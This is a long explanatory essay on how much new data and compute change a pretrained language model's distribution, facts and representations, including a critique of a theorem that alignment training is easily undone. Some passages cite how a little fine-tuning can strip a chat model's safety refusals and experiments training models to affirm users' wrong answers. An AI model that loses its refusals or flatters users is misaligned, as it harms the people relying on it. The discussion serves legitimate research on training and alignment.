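# How much data and compute it takes to change what a pretrained language model has learned

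## What does it mean to change a model's learned distribution?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, about three quarters of an English word. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest thinly over tens of thousands of other tokens. To generate text, software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, write the last step of the calculation as

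p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where x is the text so far, y is a candidate token, f(x) is a vector that the network computes from the text, g(y) is a vector that belongs to the token, and the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. The larger the product of the two vectors, the more probable the token.

A model's learned distribution is the set of these probabilities for every possible next token in every context. Nobody can write it out, so any claim about how much it has changed is based on a sample of contexts.

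Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training program runs the model over a very large general corpus, compares its probabilities at each position with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. Frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to *The Sample Efficiency Black Hole*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website.

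Later stages adjust the same parameters, usually with far less text. Midtraining is a late stage of building the base model and uses a smaller, selected mix of text. Continued pretraining trains a pretrained model further on next-token prediction, using new text such as medical papers or a language missing from the original corpus. Fine-tuning uses a comparatively small, targeted dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores the model's own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

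### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise and a token with probability 1/8 has three. Pretraining lowers cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprise per token on real text.

Suppose a pretrained model assigns probability to only four words after "She takes her tea with". A developer then trains it on text from a place where people prefer lemon.

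| Next token | Before | After | After × log₂(After ÷ Before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 1/2 | 1/8 | −0.25 |
| lemon | 1/4 | 1/2 | +0.50 |
| sugar | 1/8 | 1/4 | +0.25 |
| honey | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.5 bits. This is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of the new distribution from the old, which is the average extra surprise from using the old distribution to predict text drawn from the new one. If the new text follows the "after" column, even a perfect predictor will average 1.75 bits of surprise on this word, because people vary in what they put in their tea. The old model averages 2.25 bits, and more training can remove only the 0.5-bit difference. Using the new distribution to predict text drawn from the old one gives 0.625 bits instead, so a KL figure means little without its direction.

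A KL divergence between two models also means little unless the reader knows which contexts it was averaged over. Nielsen and colleagues define the distance between two models as the KL divergence averaged over contexts drawn from some body of data. If the tea sentence makes up one context in ten thousand in the general corpus and the model's predictions change nowhere else, the same change averages 0.00005 bits over that corpus and 0.5 bits over sentences about tea.

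Researchers also differ in what they average. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA-3-8B with the original at the first predicted token only, after keeping the ten highest-scoring candidates and rescaling their scores. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), instead compares models at every position of an answer. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL that measures each distribution against the average of the two, is symmetric, and cannot exceed one bit. Figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

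The Qwen team's results also show that a model can behave very differently while staying close to the base model on average, if the few token positions that change are the ones that determine where an answer goes. The team compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, assigned to answers to competition mathematics problems. Divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of token positions in one version and more than 98% in the other, yet both versions were much better at the problems. When the team swapped a small fraction of tokens from the trained version into the base model's answers as it wrote them, the base model progressively recovered the gain. Putting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained version's answers eliminated the gain. Supervised fine-tuning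 of the same base model changed the probabilities at far more positions.

### Outputs, facts and representations

So far "change" has meant a change in output probabilities. People who ask whether new data can alter a model often mean a change in the facts it can recall and use, or in its internal representations, the patterns of activation that encode an entity, a fact or a relation. These three do not always change together, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

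*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) distinguishes knowing a fact from memorising its wording. A model that can reproduce the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" has memorised a string. The paper uses "knowledge" to mean information that a model has stored independently of the form in which it appeared in training, so that the model can use it elsewhere.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran an experiment in which this difference is very large. They invented 100,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. They pretrained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on only these biographies. Then they fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

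With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but their accuracy on questions about the held-out people was 9.7%. Accuracy was highest for birth dates, at 33%, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the birth date always coming straight after the name. Training a larger model on 1,350 exposures to each person did not improve accuracy, and neither did trying a wide range of fine-tuning settings. When the researchers instead used five biographies per person, with varied wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy on the same kind of question rose to 96.6%.

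To find out why, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict an attribute from the model's internal activations. In the model that had seen one biography per person, a probe placed early in the text predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time. Accuracy jumped to nearly 100% at the token immediately before the employer's name. The model had apparently linked the employer to the words before it, such as the birth date and university, rather than to the person. In the model trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe predicted all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared.

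Both models recite their training text well, but they differ in where they store a fact, and therefore in whether they can retrieve it to answer a question. The experiment used small models and artificial data, and it compared two separately pretrained models rather than one model before and after an update. Still, it clearly shows that a model can predict a text almost perfectly without being able to use the facts in it.

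Fine-tuning can also change a model's outputs without erasing the facts it has learned. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 trivia questions that a base model answered correctly and its fine-tuned version got wrong. In 77.3% of these cases, the fine-tuned model's answer failed because its format or length did not fit the scoring. Putting four worked examples in the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. Some of the rest were real wrong answers, so the result does not rule out that fine-tuning destroys some knowledge, but judging by the scores alone would overestimate the damage several times over.

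*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) defines the distinction in a way that works even for models whose parameters are secret. A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply the fact in at least one setting that resembles the original text, such as a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact if it can answer four questions about it, two phrased in the direction of the text and two in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when someone asks which band played its first gig there. Each test is repeated, and the model passes if more than half of its gradable attempts are right.

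On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which were frontier models at the time, encoded 95–98%. They still failed to recall 25–33% unless they could reason before answering. The high encoding figure probably owes something to the source, since developers tend to favour Wikipedia in pretraining, and the all-four rule for knowing is strict. The gap is too wide for those choices to explain all of it, though, and other methods find one as well. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares how well three models rank candidate answers when a researcher reads their internal activations and when one uses only their outputs. The internal reading was better by 40% on average. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a model the first token of the right answer and finds that it can then often complete an answer it had got wrong. (A correct first token also rules out many wrong answers, so some of these recoveries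 may be good guesses.)

Nielsen and colleagues prove that for any KL divergence above zero, one can construct two models whose outputs are at least that close but whose internal representations no linear transformation can match. The construction makes the token vectors g(y) very long, so that both models put nearly all their probability on the same token. The models arrange the less likely tokens differently around it, but those tokens have so little probability that the disagreement adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. If the outputs agree exactly and the vectors of one model span the whole space, the representations must match up to a linear transformation. A near match in outputs, unlike an exact one, therefore need not mean that the representations are similar. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that ordinary fine-tuning produces them, and in the paper's synthetic experiments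 wider networks had more similar representations.

A small average KL divergence after training does not show that the model's facts or representations stayed the same. A model may also have stored its new data even if it fails to answer questions about it.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that a pretrained model mostly absorbs new data comes partly from posts on LessWrong, an online forum with many AI safety writers. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, from 2022, describes a language model as a prior over worlds, meaning the probabilities it assigns to possible worlds before new evidence arrives. On this view, the training corpus describes a world, a prompt adds a condition, and the model produces text from the most likely worlds in which that condition holds. Its outputs are therefore strongly biased towards the world of the training data. For example, a request for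 a lot of paperclips produces text about a person going to the shop to buy them, because that is what such text usually describes.

In December of that year, the same writer applied the picture to fine-tuning (Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*) to explain an odd result from another forum writer, Janus. When Janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, the model gave evasive answers with great confidence. The older base model, davinci, didn't do this. Jozdien suggested that the fine-tuning text, which was more polite and neutral than any ordinary human writing, acted as evidence about which world the model should simulate, and so shifted the prior towards worlds where people talk like that. Because the new data was "weighted heavily", it also narrowed the prior, so the model became more confident about which world it was simulating and returned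 to it quickly when a user inserted something out of place.

This is a helpful way to think, but it does not by itself favour absorption. If a fine-tuning token counted for no more than a pretraining token, a small dataset should hardly have changed the model, yet text-davinci-002 had changed a good deal. The outcome depends on how much a new token counts relative to an old one, which the post does not estimate. A model's tendency to drift back after a strange sentence in the prompt also reveals little about training, since a prompt does not change the parameters. Jozdien asked readers to expect "middling confidence" in the conclusions.

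*Conditioning Prompts and Fine Tuning*, also on LessWrong, has a more exact version for one case: reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence from the pretrained model. If training runs to its optimum, the probability of a text x becomes

π′(x) ∝ π(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where π(x) is its probability under the pretrained model, r(x) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of a Bayesian update with the pretrained model as the prior. A text with probability zero stays at zero. Any other text can overtake its rivals, and the price grows only with the logarithm of the odds: if the pretrained model makes one text a million times likelier than another, a reward difference of about 14β brings them level. But the formula describes where training ends up, and leaves open how much data it takes to get there. The post concedes that some targets would need an unrealistic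 number of samples. One example is text that opens with the factorisation of a large number, since training would almost never come across a success to reward.

*Archetypal Transfer Learning* (MiguelDev, 2023) describes a method of fine-tuning on artificial stories that share a few ideals, such as self-sacrifice for the good of humanity. MiguelDev reported the experiment in *Exploring Functional Decision Theory (FDT) and a modified version (ModFDT)*, posted on 5 July 2023. ChatGPT wrote 472 stories in which an AI shuts itself down with the words "activate oath" when it becomes a danger to people. MiguelDev fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on the stories, then ran it 75 times on each of three prompts about AI experiments and disasters. The model triggered the shutdown in 98 of the 225 runs, and MiguelDev scored another 74 as false triggers. The phrase came up only twice across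 675 general questions.

In the comments, a reader objected that writing billions of tokens of such data would cost more than the training itself. The author replied with a hunch that "there is a pareto ratio that guides these distributional shifts", presumably meaning that a small, well-chosen part of the data causes most of the shift. The author admitted to having no proof, but cited a 2.9 MB file that had shifted a 6 GB model.

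That comparison is less informative than it looks, because 6 GB is the size of GPT-2 XL's parameters, while the stories had to compete with the text the model saw in pretraining. The file is roughly 700,000 tokens. The experiment used one dataset of one size, and estimating a ratio would require results from a series of sizes. It also measured only how often a phrase appeared, not how far the rest of the distribution moved or what changed inside the model. It does show that a small file can give a model a new habit that appears mostly in the contexts it was meant for.

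All of these except the formula for the penalised optimum are conjectures, and none of them bounds how much data a given change requires. Other writers have since offered an argument based on token counts and a theorem about elasticity, the claimed tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to its pretraining distribution when trained further.

### The question in testable form

Testing the claim requires a chosen measure of change and a record of how much change a given number of tokens and amount of compute produce. The experimenter starts with a model pretrained on D tokens and sets a target in advance. For output probabilities, the target might be a given drop in loss on a new body of text. For facts, it might be correct answers to reworded questions about 90% of a set of new facts. For representations, it might be a probe that can read those facts from the model's activations when a name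 is mentioned. The experimenter then finds T, the number of new tokens needed to reach the target, and records the learning rate, the number of repetitions, the compute (which grows roughly with parameters times tokens) and any rise in loss on the old text.

If pretraining data makes a model harder to change only through its quantity, T should grow in proportion to D, so a model with ten times the pretraining data should need about ten times as much new text to reach the same target. If T hardly changes as D grows, the quantity of pretraining data is not what makes the model hard to change. T may well depend on D differently for loss than for facts, so a result for one target may not apply to others.

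## Why would new data be absorbed into what is already there?

The simplest argument for absorption counts tokens. Suppose a model has to fit n old tokens and m new ones in a single pool, and some event has probability p_old in the old text and p_new in the new. The probability that minimises cross-entropy loss on the pool is the event's overall frequency:

p = [n / (n + m)] · p_old + [m / (n + m)] · p_new

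When an estimate pools n old tokens with m new ones, the new data gets a weight of m/(n + m). If an event has probability 0.01 in 10 trillion old tokens and 0.5 in 10 billion new ones, the new data's weight is about 0.001 and the pooled estimate is about 0.0105, barely above the old 0.01. Raising the estimate to 0.25 would take about 9.6 trillion new tokens. The number of new tokens needed for a given weight grows in proportion to n, because the weight depends on the ratio of new tokens to old. The elasticity theorem also starts from the relative sizes of the two datasets.

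This toy model has one frequency in place of a network. It roughly describes one real procedure, shuffling the new documents into the old corpus and training a fresh model on the mixture. Even then, each dataset should be weighted by how often it contains the relevant context rather than by its total number of tokens, because a language model's probabilities depend on context. Suppose the event can happen only after a certain phrase, which appears once per million tokens in the old text and once per thousand in the new. With the same dataset sizes as before, both datasets contain the phrase 10 million times, so the new data has a weight of one half and the pooled estimate is 0.255.

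A corpus can therefore be tiny compared with the pretraining data and still dominate on its own subject. This may partly explain why adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training corpus cut the rate at which base models chose misaligned actions from 45% to 9% in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

### Small errors

A model may also learn little from new text because it already predicts most of it. Each candidate token has a score, or logit, which is the product f(x) · g(y) in the formula for next-token probabilities. The gradient of the loss with respect to that score is the token's predicted probability minus its actual probability, which is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. Training pushes the score in the opposite direction. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this push, actual minus predicted, the token force.

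In the tea example, the model initially gives lemon a probability of 1/4. If the next word is "lemon", training pushes its score up by 3/4 of a unit and pushes every other word's score down by that word's probability, which is 1/2 for milk and 1/8 each for sugar and honey. If the model had given lemon a probability of 0.99, the upward push would be only 0.01. Over many sentences from the lemon-drinking region, the average push on each word is its frequency there minus its predicted probability: +1/4 for lemon, +1/8 for sugar, −3/8 for milk and nothing for honey. Text that follows the old distribution exactly gives no consistent push, no matter how much of it there is.

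But n does not appear in this calculation. Old data weakens the update only by helping the model predict the new text, which leaves less to learn. Where the new text contradicts the old, the model's error is large, which makes the update large.

To separate the two cases, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and skipped every token whose energy exceeded a threshold. They define a token's energy as the squared length of its force. Energy ranges from 0, when the model was certain and right, to 2, when it was certain and wrong. Skipping tokens above 1.8 or 1.5 changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points. With a threshold of 1.0, the models learned much less, and some ended up almost where they had started. The models evidently learned little from the remaining tokens, which they had predicted fairly well.

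Small errors can still add up if they all point the same way. The same training made the models less likely to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Every worked solution slightly raised the probability of openings like "To solve this", and over many examples this lowered the probability of A, B, C and D. Skipping the high-energy tokens hardly affected this drift. The standard optimizer, AdamW, also gives small errors more effect than the gradient formula suggests, because it divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. A long run of small, consistent errors can therefore move the parameters about as far as a run of large ones.

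New data can also seem to have been absorbed without effect if an experimenter stops training early and looks only at the model's answers. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that the probability of an initially very unlikely target stays nearly flat for a long time, then jumps suddenly. This happens because training changes the scores, and the target's probability barely rises until its score is close to its rivals'. The log-odds of a token that starts at one in a million must rise by 13.8 nats (natural-log units) for its probability to reach one half. After two thirds of that rise, its probability is still only about 1%.

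### Filing by context

A model could also learn new text thoroughly and leave its other answers alone. One can picture its prediction as a mixture over kinds of source:

p(y | x) = Σ p(s | x) · p(y | x, s)

Here s might be a medical journal, a recipe or a forum thread, and p(s | x) is how strongly the text so far suggests each. Training on a new kind of text adds another source to the sum. In contexts that do not suggest this source, its term is close to zero, so the predictions barely change. This is another toy model, and it predicts that more text of the same kind will improve the language model on that kind of text without spreading the change to other contexts.

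Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found a very narrow case of this. They fine-tuned small models, mainly the 410-million-parameter Pythia, on the capitals of invented countries. First, they trained one model on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B") and another on the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both models identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

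Both models could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new facts they were tested on. When the request was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the model from the statements-only stage got 0.0% right and the other got 97.7%. Training four times as long on the new facts left the first model's score at zero. Earlier practice with currencies in place of capitals raised it to 90%, and even practice with wrong capitals raised it to 64%. A little experience connecting one form of request with another therefore made facts learned later available in both. The last few words before the answer mattered a great deal, but surprisingly, putting an unrelated 30-token passage in front of the request did not change which forms worked.

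A habit can also stay tied to the context in which it was learned. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 versions of two chat models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each version learned one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or confirming a user's wrong solution, under one of 15 system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. The researchers measured how much more often each version showed its habit under its training prompt than under other prompts. This difference tended to be larger when the model's average activations under the training prompt, measured before training, were further from those under the default prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts.

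The correlations leave much of the variation unexplained, but an intervention supports the same conclusion. When the team first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it did by default, habits it then learned under the playful prompt spread more to other prompts. The gap between how often it confirmed wrong solutions under the playful prompt and under the others fell from 26 percentage points to 5.6.

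Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for why similarity matters. To a first approximation, one part of the effect that a training step in context u has on a prediction in context o is

η · (g_o · g_u) · (h_o · h_u)

where η is the learning rate, g is the token force in each context and h is the network's final internal state. A second part passes through the earlier layers and also depends on how similar the states are. If the two states have nothing in common, the step has no effect on the other prediction. In practice internal states usually overlap somewhat, so a model rarely keeps two contexts fully apart.

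They tested this by teaching a base model to answer general-knowledge questions in one response format and then training it on the mathematics problems in either the same format or a different one. The model learned the mathematics in both cases, but when the formats matched, it became much worse at following instructions. When they differed, it largely kept its behaviour in the original format, and the damage appeared in the mathematics format instead.

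Filing by context is the kind of absorption with the best experimental support, but it depends little on the amount of old data. A developer can weaken it without adding any tokens, by training under the default prompt or by using several forms.

### Why training in sequence does not count

The counting argument assumes that a model fits all its data at once. But when a developer trains a finished model on new text, the training program starts from the current parameters and any running averages the optimizer keeps. Neither records how many tokens the model has already been trained on.

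Another toy model makes the difference clear. Let each batch move the estimate p by a fraction h of the distance to that batch's frequency. If h is constant, the new data has a weight of

1 − (1 − h)^m

after m batches, and the amount of old data drops out. The 10 billion new tokens of the earlier example make 2,500 batches of 4 million tokens each. In the table below, k is the number of batches so far, old and new together.

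| Rule | Weight of new data | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all the data | 0.001 | 0.0105 |
| In sequence, h = 1/k | 0.001 | 0.0105 |
| In sequence, h = 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| In sequence, h = 0.0000001 | 0.00025 | 0.0101 |

With a step size of h = 0.001, the estimate passes 0.25 after 673 batches, or about 2.7 billion tokens, whereas pooling needed 9.6 trillion. Only a step size that shrinks as 1/k weights all the batches equally, so absorption in this model depends on the step-size schedule. If the step is small enough, the new data counts for even less than its share of the tokens.

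The h in this model is not the learning rate that developers quote. It stands for the share of the remaining error that one batch removes, which also depends on the optimizer and on how the network is built. But real training has a similar kind of memory. At each step AdamW shrinks every parameter slightly, which is called weight decay, and then adds an update computed from the latest batch. *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) showed that this makes the parameters a moving average of past updates, with recent ones weighted more. If α_i is the learning rate times the weight decay at step i, then the weight of update i in the final parameters is, as Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, write it,

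c_i = α_i · (1 − α_{i+1}) · (1 − α_{i+2}) · … · (1 − α_T)

where T is the last step. With a constant learning rate, the weights fall off exponentially into the past, over a window of roughly 1/α updates. A falling learning rate evens them out, and for any set of weights that adds up to one, some schedule produces it.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.0003 and the weight decay is 0.1, a typical value. The window is then about 33,000 updates, or 130 billion tokens at 4 million per batch, so most of a 10-trillion-token corpus lies outside it. Another 2,500 updates at the same learning rate would make up 7% of the average, about seventy times their share of all training updates.

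These figures describe the parameters, and a 7% share of the average can change behaviour by much more or less than 7%. The calculation also treats each update as fixed, but an update depends on the parameters at that moment, as *Straight to Zero* acknowledges. The model doesn't forget everything it learned before the window, because it keeps learning most of the same things from later pretraining text. New text from a narrow field doesn't cover most of those things, so developers often mix old data back in.

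Experiments on real networks support the main point. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured the loss of finished models on each of their training batches, in the original order. In models of 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, the loss was lowest on batches from a later stretch of training, while on early batches it was about the same as on text the model had never seen. The learning-rate schedule and the weight decay largely determined where this stretch fell. The moving-average weights alone did not predict the losses well, because early updates had lost even more influence than those weights implied.

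The team then trained 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a mix rich in code. Each model got the code-rich text in a different tenth of its training. The models trained on the same amount of each kind of text but ended with different losses on code. The best position for the code-rich text was where the retention curve was lowest. Under a schedule that cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, that position came before the cut. Text after the cut had less effect because each update to the weights was small.

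Developers can bring training closer to counting. Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, tried a form of weight decay whose memory lengthens during training, as the memory of a 1/k average does. For the optimizers that benefited, the advantage over ordinary weight decay grew with the length of the run. Their models had at most 253 million parameters, so whether the pattern holds for frontier models is an open question.

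Most pretraining runs end with a low learning rate. If a developer continues training at that rate, new data will have little effect and the model will seem to absorb it. Developers who want a larger effect raise the rate again. Long pretraining may still make a network harder to change in some other way, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect this.

### Reweighting hypotheses

Pooling and moving averages both re-estimate frequencies. Jozdien instead describes fine-tuning as using new data to shift probability among hypotheses the model already has about what kind of text it is predicting.

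In Bayesian terms, each new document adds its evidence to the prior log-odds between two hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis B starts at odds of one to a million against hypothesis A, or about 20 bits behind. If each new document is 1.4 times as probable under B as under A, it supplies about half a bit, so about forty documents make the two equally likely. Twenty more make B about a thousand times more likely than A. Every prediction that differs between A and B then changes at once, including predictions about subjects the documents never mentioned. For instance, if B is "this text comes from the lemon-drinking region", sentences about tea can change what the model predicts about breakfast.

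Forty documents are enough only if the old corpus left the odds against B at no more than about a million to one. If A and B had also disagreed about 10 billion old documents, at half a bit each in favour of A, B would start 5 billion bits behind and forty documents would not close the gap. In that case the Bayesian model resists new data much as the counting model does. A few documents can change which hypothesis the model favours when A and B fit the old corpus about equally well, or when the hypotheses concern which of many familiar kinds of text or speaker produced the current text. The model must also have the hypothesis already, because reweighting old hypotheses cannot teach it the capital of a country that a researcher has just invented.

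Several results suggest that models hold hypotheses of this sort about characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the open model OLMo-3 already had directions in its activations that correspond to character traits. These directions could still steer its behaviour after it had become a chat model. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models on third-person stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could carry over to the Assistant. Strict filing by context would have kept those traits inside the stories, whereas reweighting allows the transfer if the model represents the Assistant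 and the human characters in overlapping ways.

None of this shows that fine-tuning follows the 20-bit arithmetic. The closest measurements concern evidence in a prompt, which leaves the parameters unchanged. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) cites work that observed trained transformers keeping and updating probabilities over the possible sources of a text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the log-odds of a concept as rising with the number of examples in the prompt, though less than proportionally. A steady rise in log-odds produces an S-shaped curve in probability. For example, B would still have only about a 0.1% chance after twenty of its forty documents.

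Models also depart from Bayes' rule in how much they rely on what they believed before. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) fits the final log-odds between two candidate answers as

final log-odds = w × (log-odds before the evidence) + (effect of the evidence)

A Bayesian reasoner would have w = 1, where w is the weight given to earlier leanings. On an arithmetic task, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models, so a 20-bit deficit would count as only 4 to 13 bits. These models gave their earlier leanings too little weight, which is the opposite of what the absorption claim would suggest. However, a model might treat evidence differently when it encounters it in training.

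A model's current answer also gives little indication of how much evidence would change it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, which is the model's current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that prediction is worth. For an ideal reasoner, the weight equals the amount of evidence behind the belief. In the open-weight models the paper examines, the weight depended less on the amount of evidence than on its form and on the question used to read out the belief. The largest models came no closer to the ideal than the smallest.

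## What bounds have been proved?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the counting argument into a theorem in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, where "alignment" means training a model to behave as its developers intend, for example by refusing harmful requests. They claim that further fine-tuning undoes what a model learned from a small dataset much faster than what it learned from a large one, and they use this to explain why a little extra training can remove a chat model's safety behavior.

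They define the change made by fine-tuning a model on a dataset D_a as elastic if some simple procedure, using a dataset much smaller than D_a, can bring the model back to within a fixed distance of where it started. They use the theorem to explain why so little data should be enough.

### The model as a compressor

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. With a standard method called arithmetic coding, the compressed length of a text is about equal to its total surprise under the model. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length, so lowering the loss lowers this rate.

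Ji and colleagues replace the network with a simpler compressor. They write each response in a dataset as a string of 0s and 1s and arrange the strings in a binary tree. Each node stands for a possible opening, and its weight is the share of responses that begin that way. A model of limited size cannot learn the whole tree, so they keep only the top d levels and assume that a larger model has a larger d. The compressor gives shorter codes to more common branches. It cuts text longer than d symbols into pieces of at most d symbols and codes each piece separately.

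If there are several datasets, each node's weight is the average of its weights in the individual datasets, weighted by dataset size. This is the pooling formula from the counting argument, so the theorem also assumes that the model fits all its data at once.

To compare datasets, the paper uses a normalised compression rate,

γ = log M − (compression rate on the dataset)

where M is the number of end points, or leaves, in the pruned tree. A code that treated all leaves as equally likely would cost log M, so γ is the saving over that code. With eight leaves the uniform code costs three bits, and a model that needs two bits on average saves one. (The paper also divides by the depth of the tree, which makes no difference here.) By this formula a larger γ is better, but the paper's text describes a smaller one as better.

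### The elasticity theorem

The theorem concerns three datasets. D₁ is large and stands for pretraining, D₂ is smaller and stands for alignment training, and D₃ is a small perturbation, such as a user's own fine-tuning data. Let k be the size of D₁ divided by that of D₂, which is large, and let l be the size of D₃ divided by that of D₂, which is small. As D₃ grows,

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with both rates of change positive

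where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues interpret a positive rate as worsening compression. On that reading, the model gets worse on both earlier datasets, but about k times as fast on the smaller one.

The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset corresponds to stretch. With 10 trillion pretraining tokens and 1 billion alignment tokens, the ratio of dataset sizes, k, is 10,000. A change of 0.00001 nats per token in the loss on pretraining text would then correspond to a change of about 0.1 nats per token on the alignment data, up to the unknown constant.

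### Checking the proof

The proof assumes that the leaf weights of every dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few leaves are very heavy and most are light. It also assumes that the weights in different datasets are independent, although real datasets in the same language have much in common. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

It turns out to matter little, because there is a shorter route to the factor k. A model that fits the pool of D₁ and D₂ as well as possible has minimised k·L₁ + L₂, where L₁ and L₂ are its average losses on the two datasets. Near a minimum, a very small change to the model leaves this sum the same, so

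k · ΔL₁ + ΔL₂ = 0

The loss on the smaller dataset therefore changes k times as fast as the loss on the larger one, whatever the distributions look like. If the model gets slightly worse on one dataset, it must get better on the other, so a plank on a pivot near one end is a closer analogy than two springs.

The published proof gets two positive rates because of an approximation. To calculate the rate for D₁, it replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the scaled weights of a leaf in D₁ and D₂. It then subtracts two nearly equal quantities, and the discarded term is slightly larger than their difference. Restoring that term makes the rate for D₁ negative. Since γ is a saving, the corrected formulas imply that a random perturbation improves the fit to the smaller dataset and worsens the fit to the larger one.

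This example shows why the direction depends on what the new data contains. Suppose D₁ has 100 harmful requests for every one in D₂, and 10% of the responses to them in D₁ and 90% in D₂ are refusals. A model fitted to both datasets refuses 10.8% of harmful requests. A developer then adds a third dataset, one hundredth the size of D₂, and refits the model to all three. The table gives the changes in loss in millionths of a nat.

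| Refusals in the third dataset | Change in loss on D₂ | Change in loss on D₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +88 | −0.88 |
| 50% | −319 | +3.2 |
| 100% | −727 | +7.3 |

The ratio is 100 in every row, as expected. Only the dataset without refusals undoes some of the alignment, because it contradicts D₂.

A bigger problem is that the example starts with a model that has hardly been aligned. It refuses only 10.8% of harmful requests, after training on alignment data in which 90% of such requests are refused. Developers get much larger effects because they train on the alignment data last. If a developer did this until the loss on D₂ could fall no further, a slight further change to the model would barely affect that loss but could immediately change the loss on D₁, which is the reverse of the theorem's ratio. Most developers stop well before that point, and the theorem does not cover the point where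 they stop.

The theorem establishes a ratio between two rates for a model that has fitted a pool of data perfectly. It does not establish how many tokens it takes to change a model or to change it back. Ji and colleagues leave open how much data is needed for elasticity to appear.

### Resistance and rebound

The paper's experiments are separate evidence, since they use real models trained in sequence. Ji and colleagues looked for two effects: resistance, the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution, and rebound, a fast return towards that distribution after fine-tuning.

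To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B on three datasets, one each of instructions, truthful answers and safe answers. They saved a version of each model after each third of the data and collected that version's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones ("forward") and later versions on the answers of earlier ones ("inverse"). The training loss was lower in the inverse direction in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096.

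The consistency is impressive, but the two directions use different target texts. Answers from an earlier version might be easier for any model to predict. Training an unrelated model on both sets of answers would help to distinguish this possibility from resistance. A lower loss also doesn't necessarily mean that a model needs fewer tokens to reach a target.

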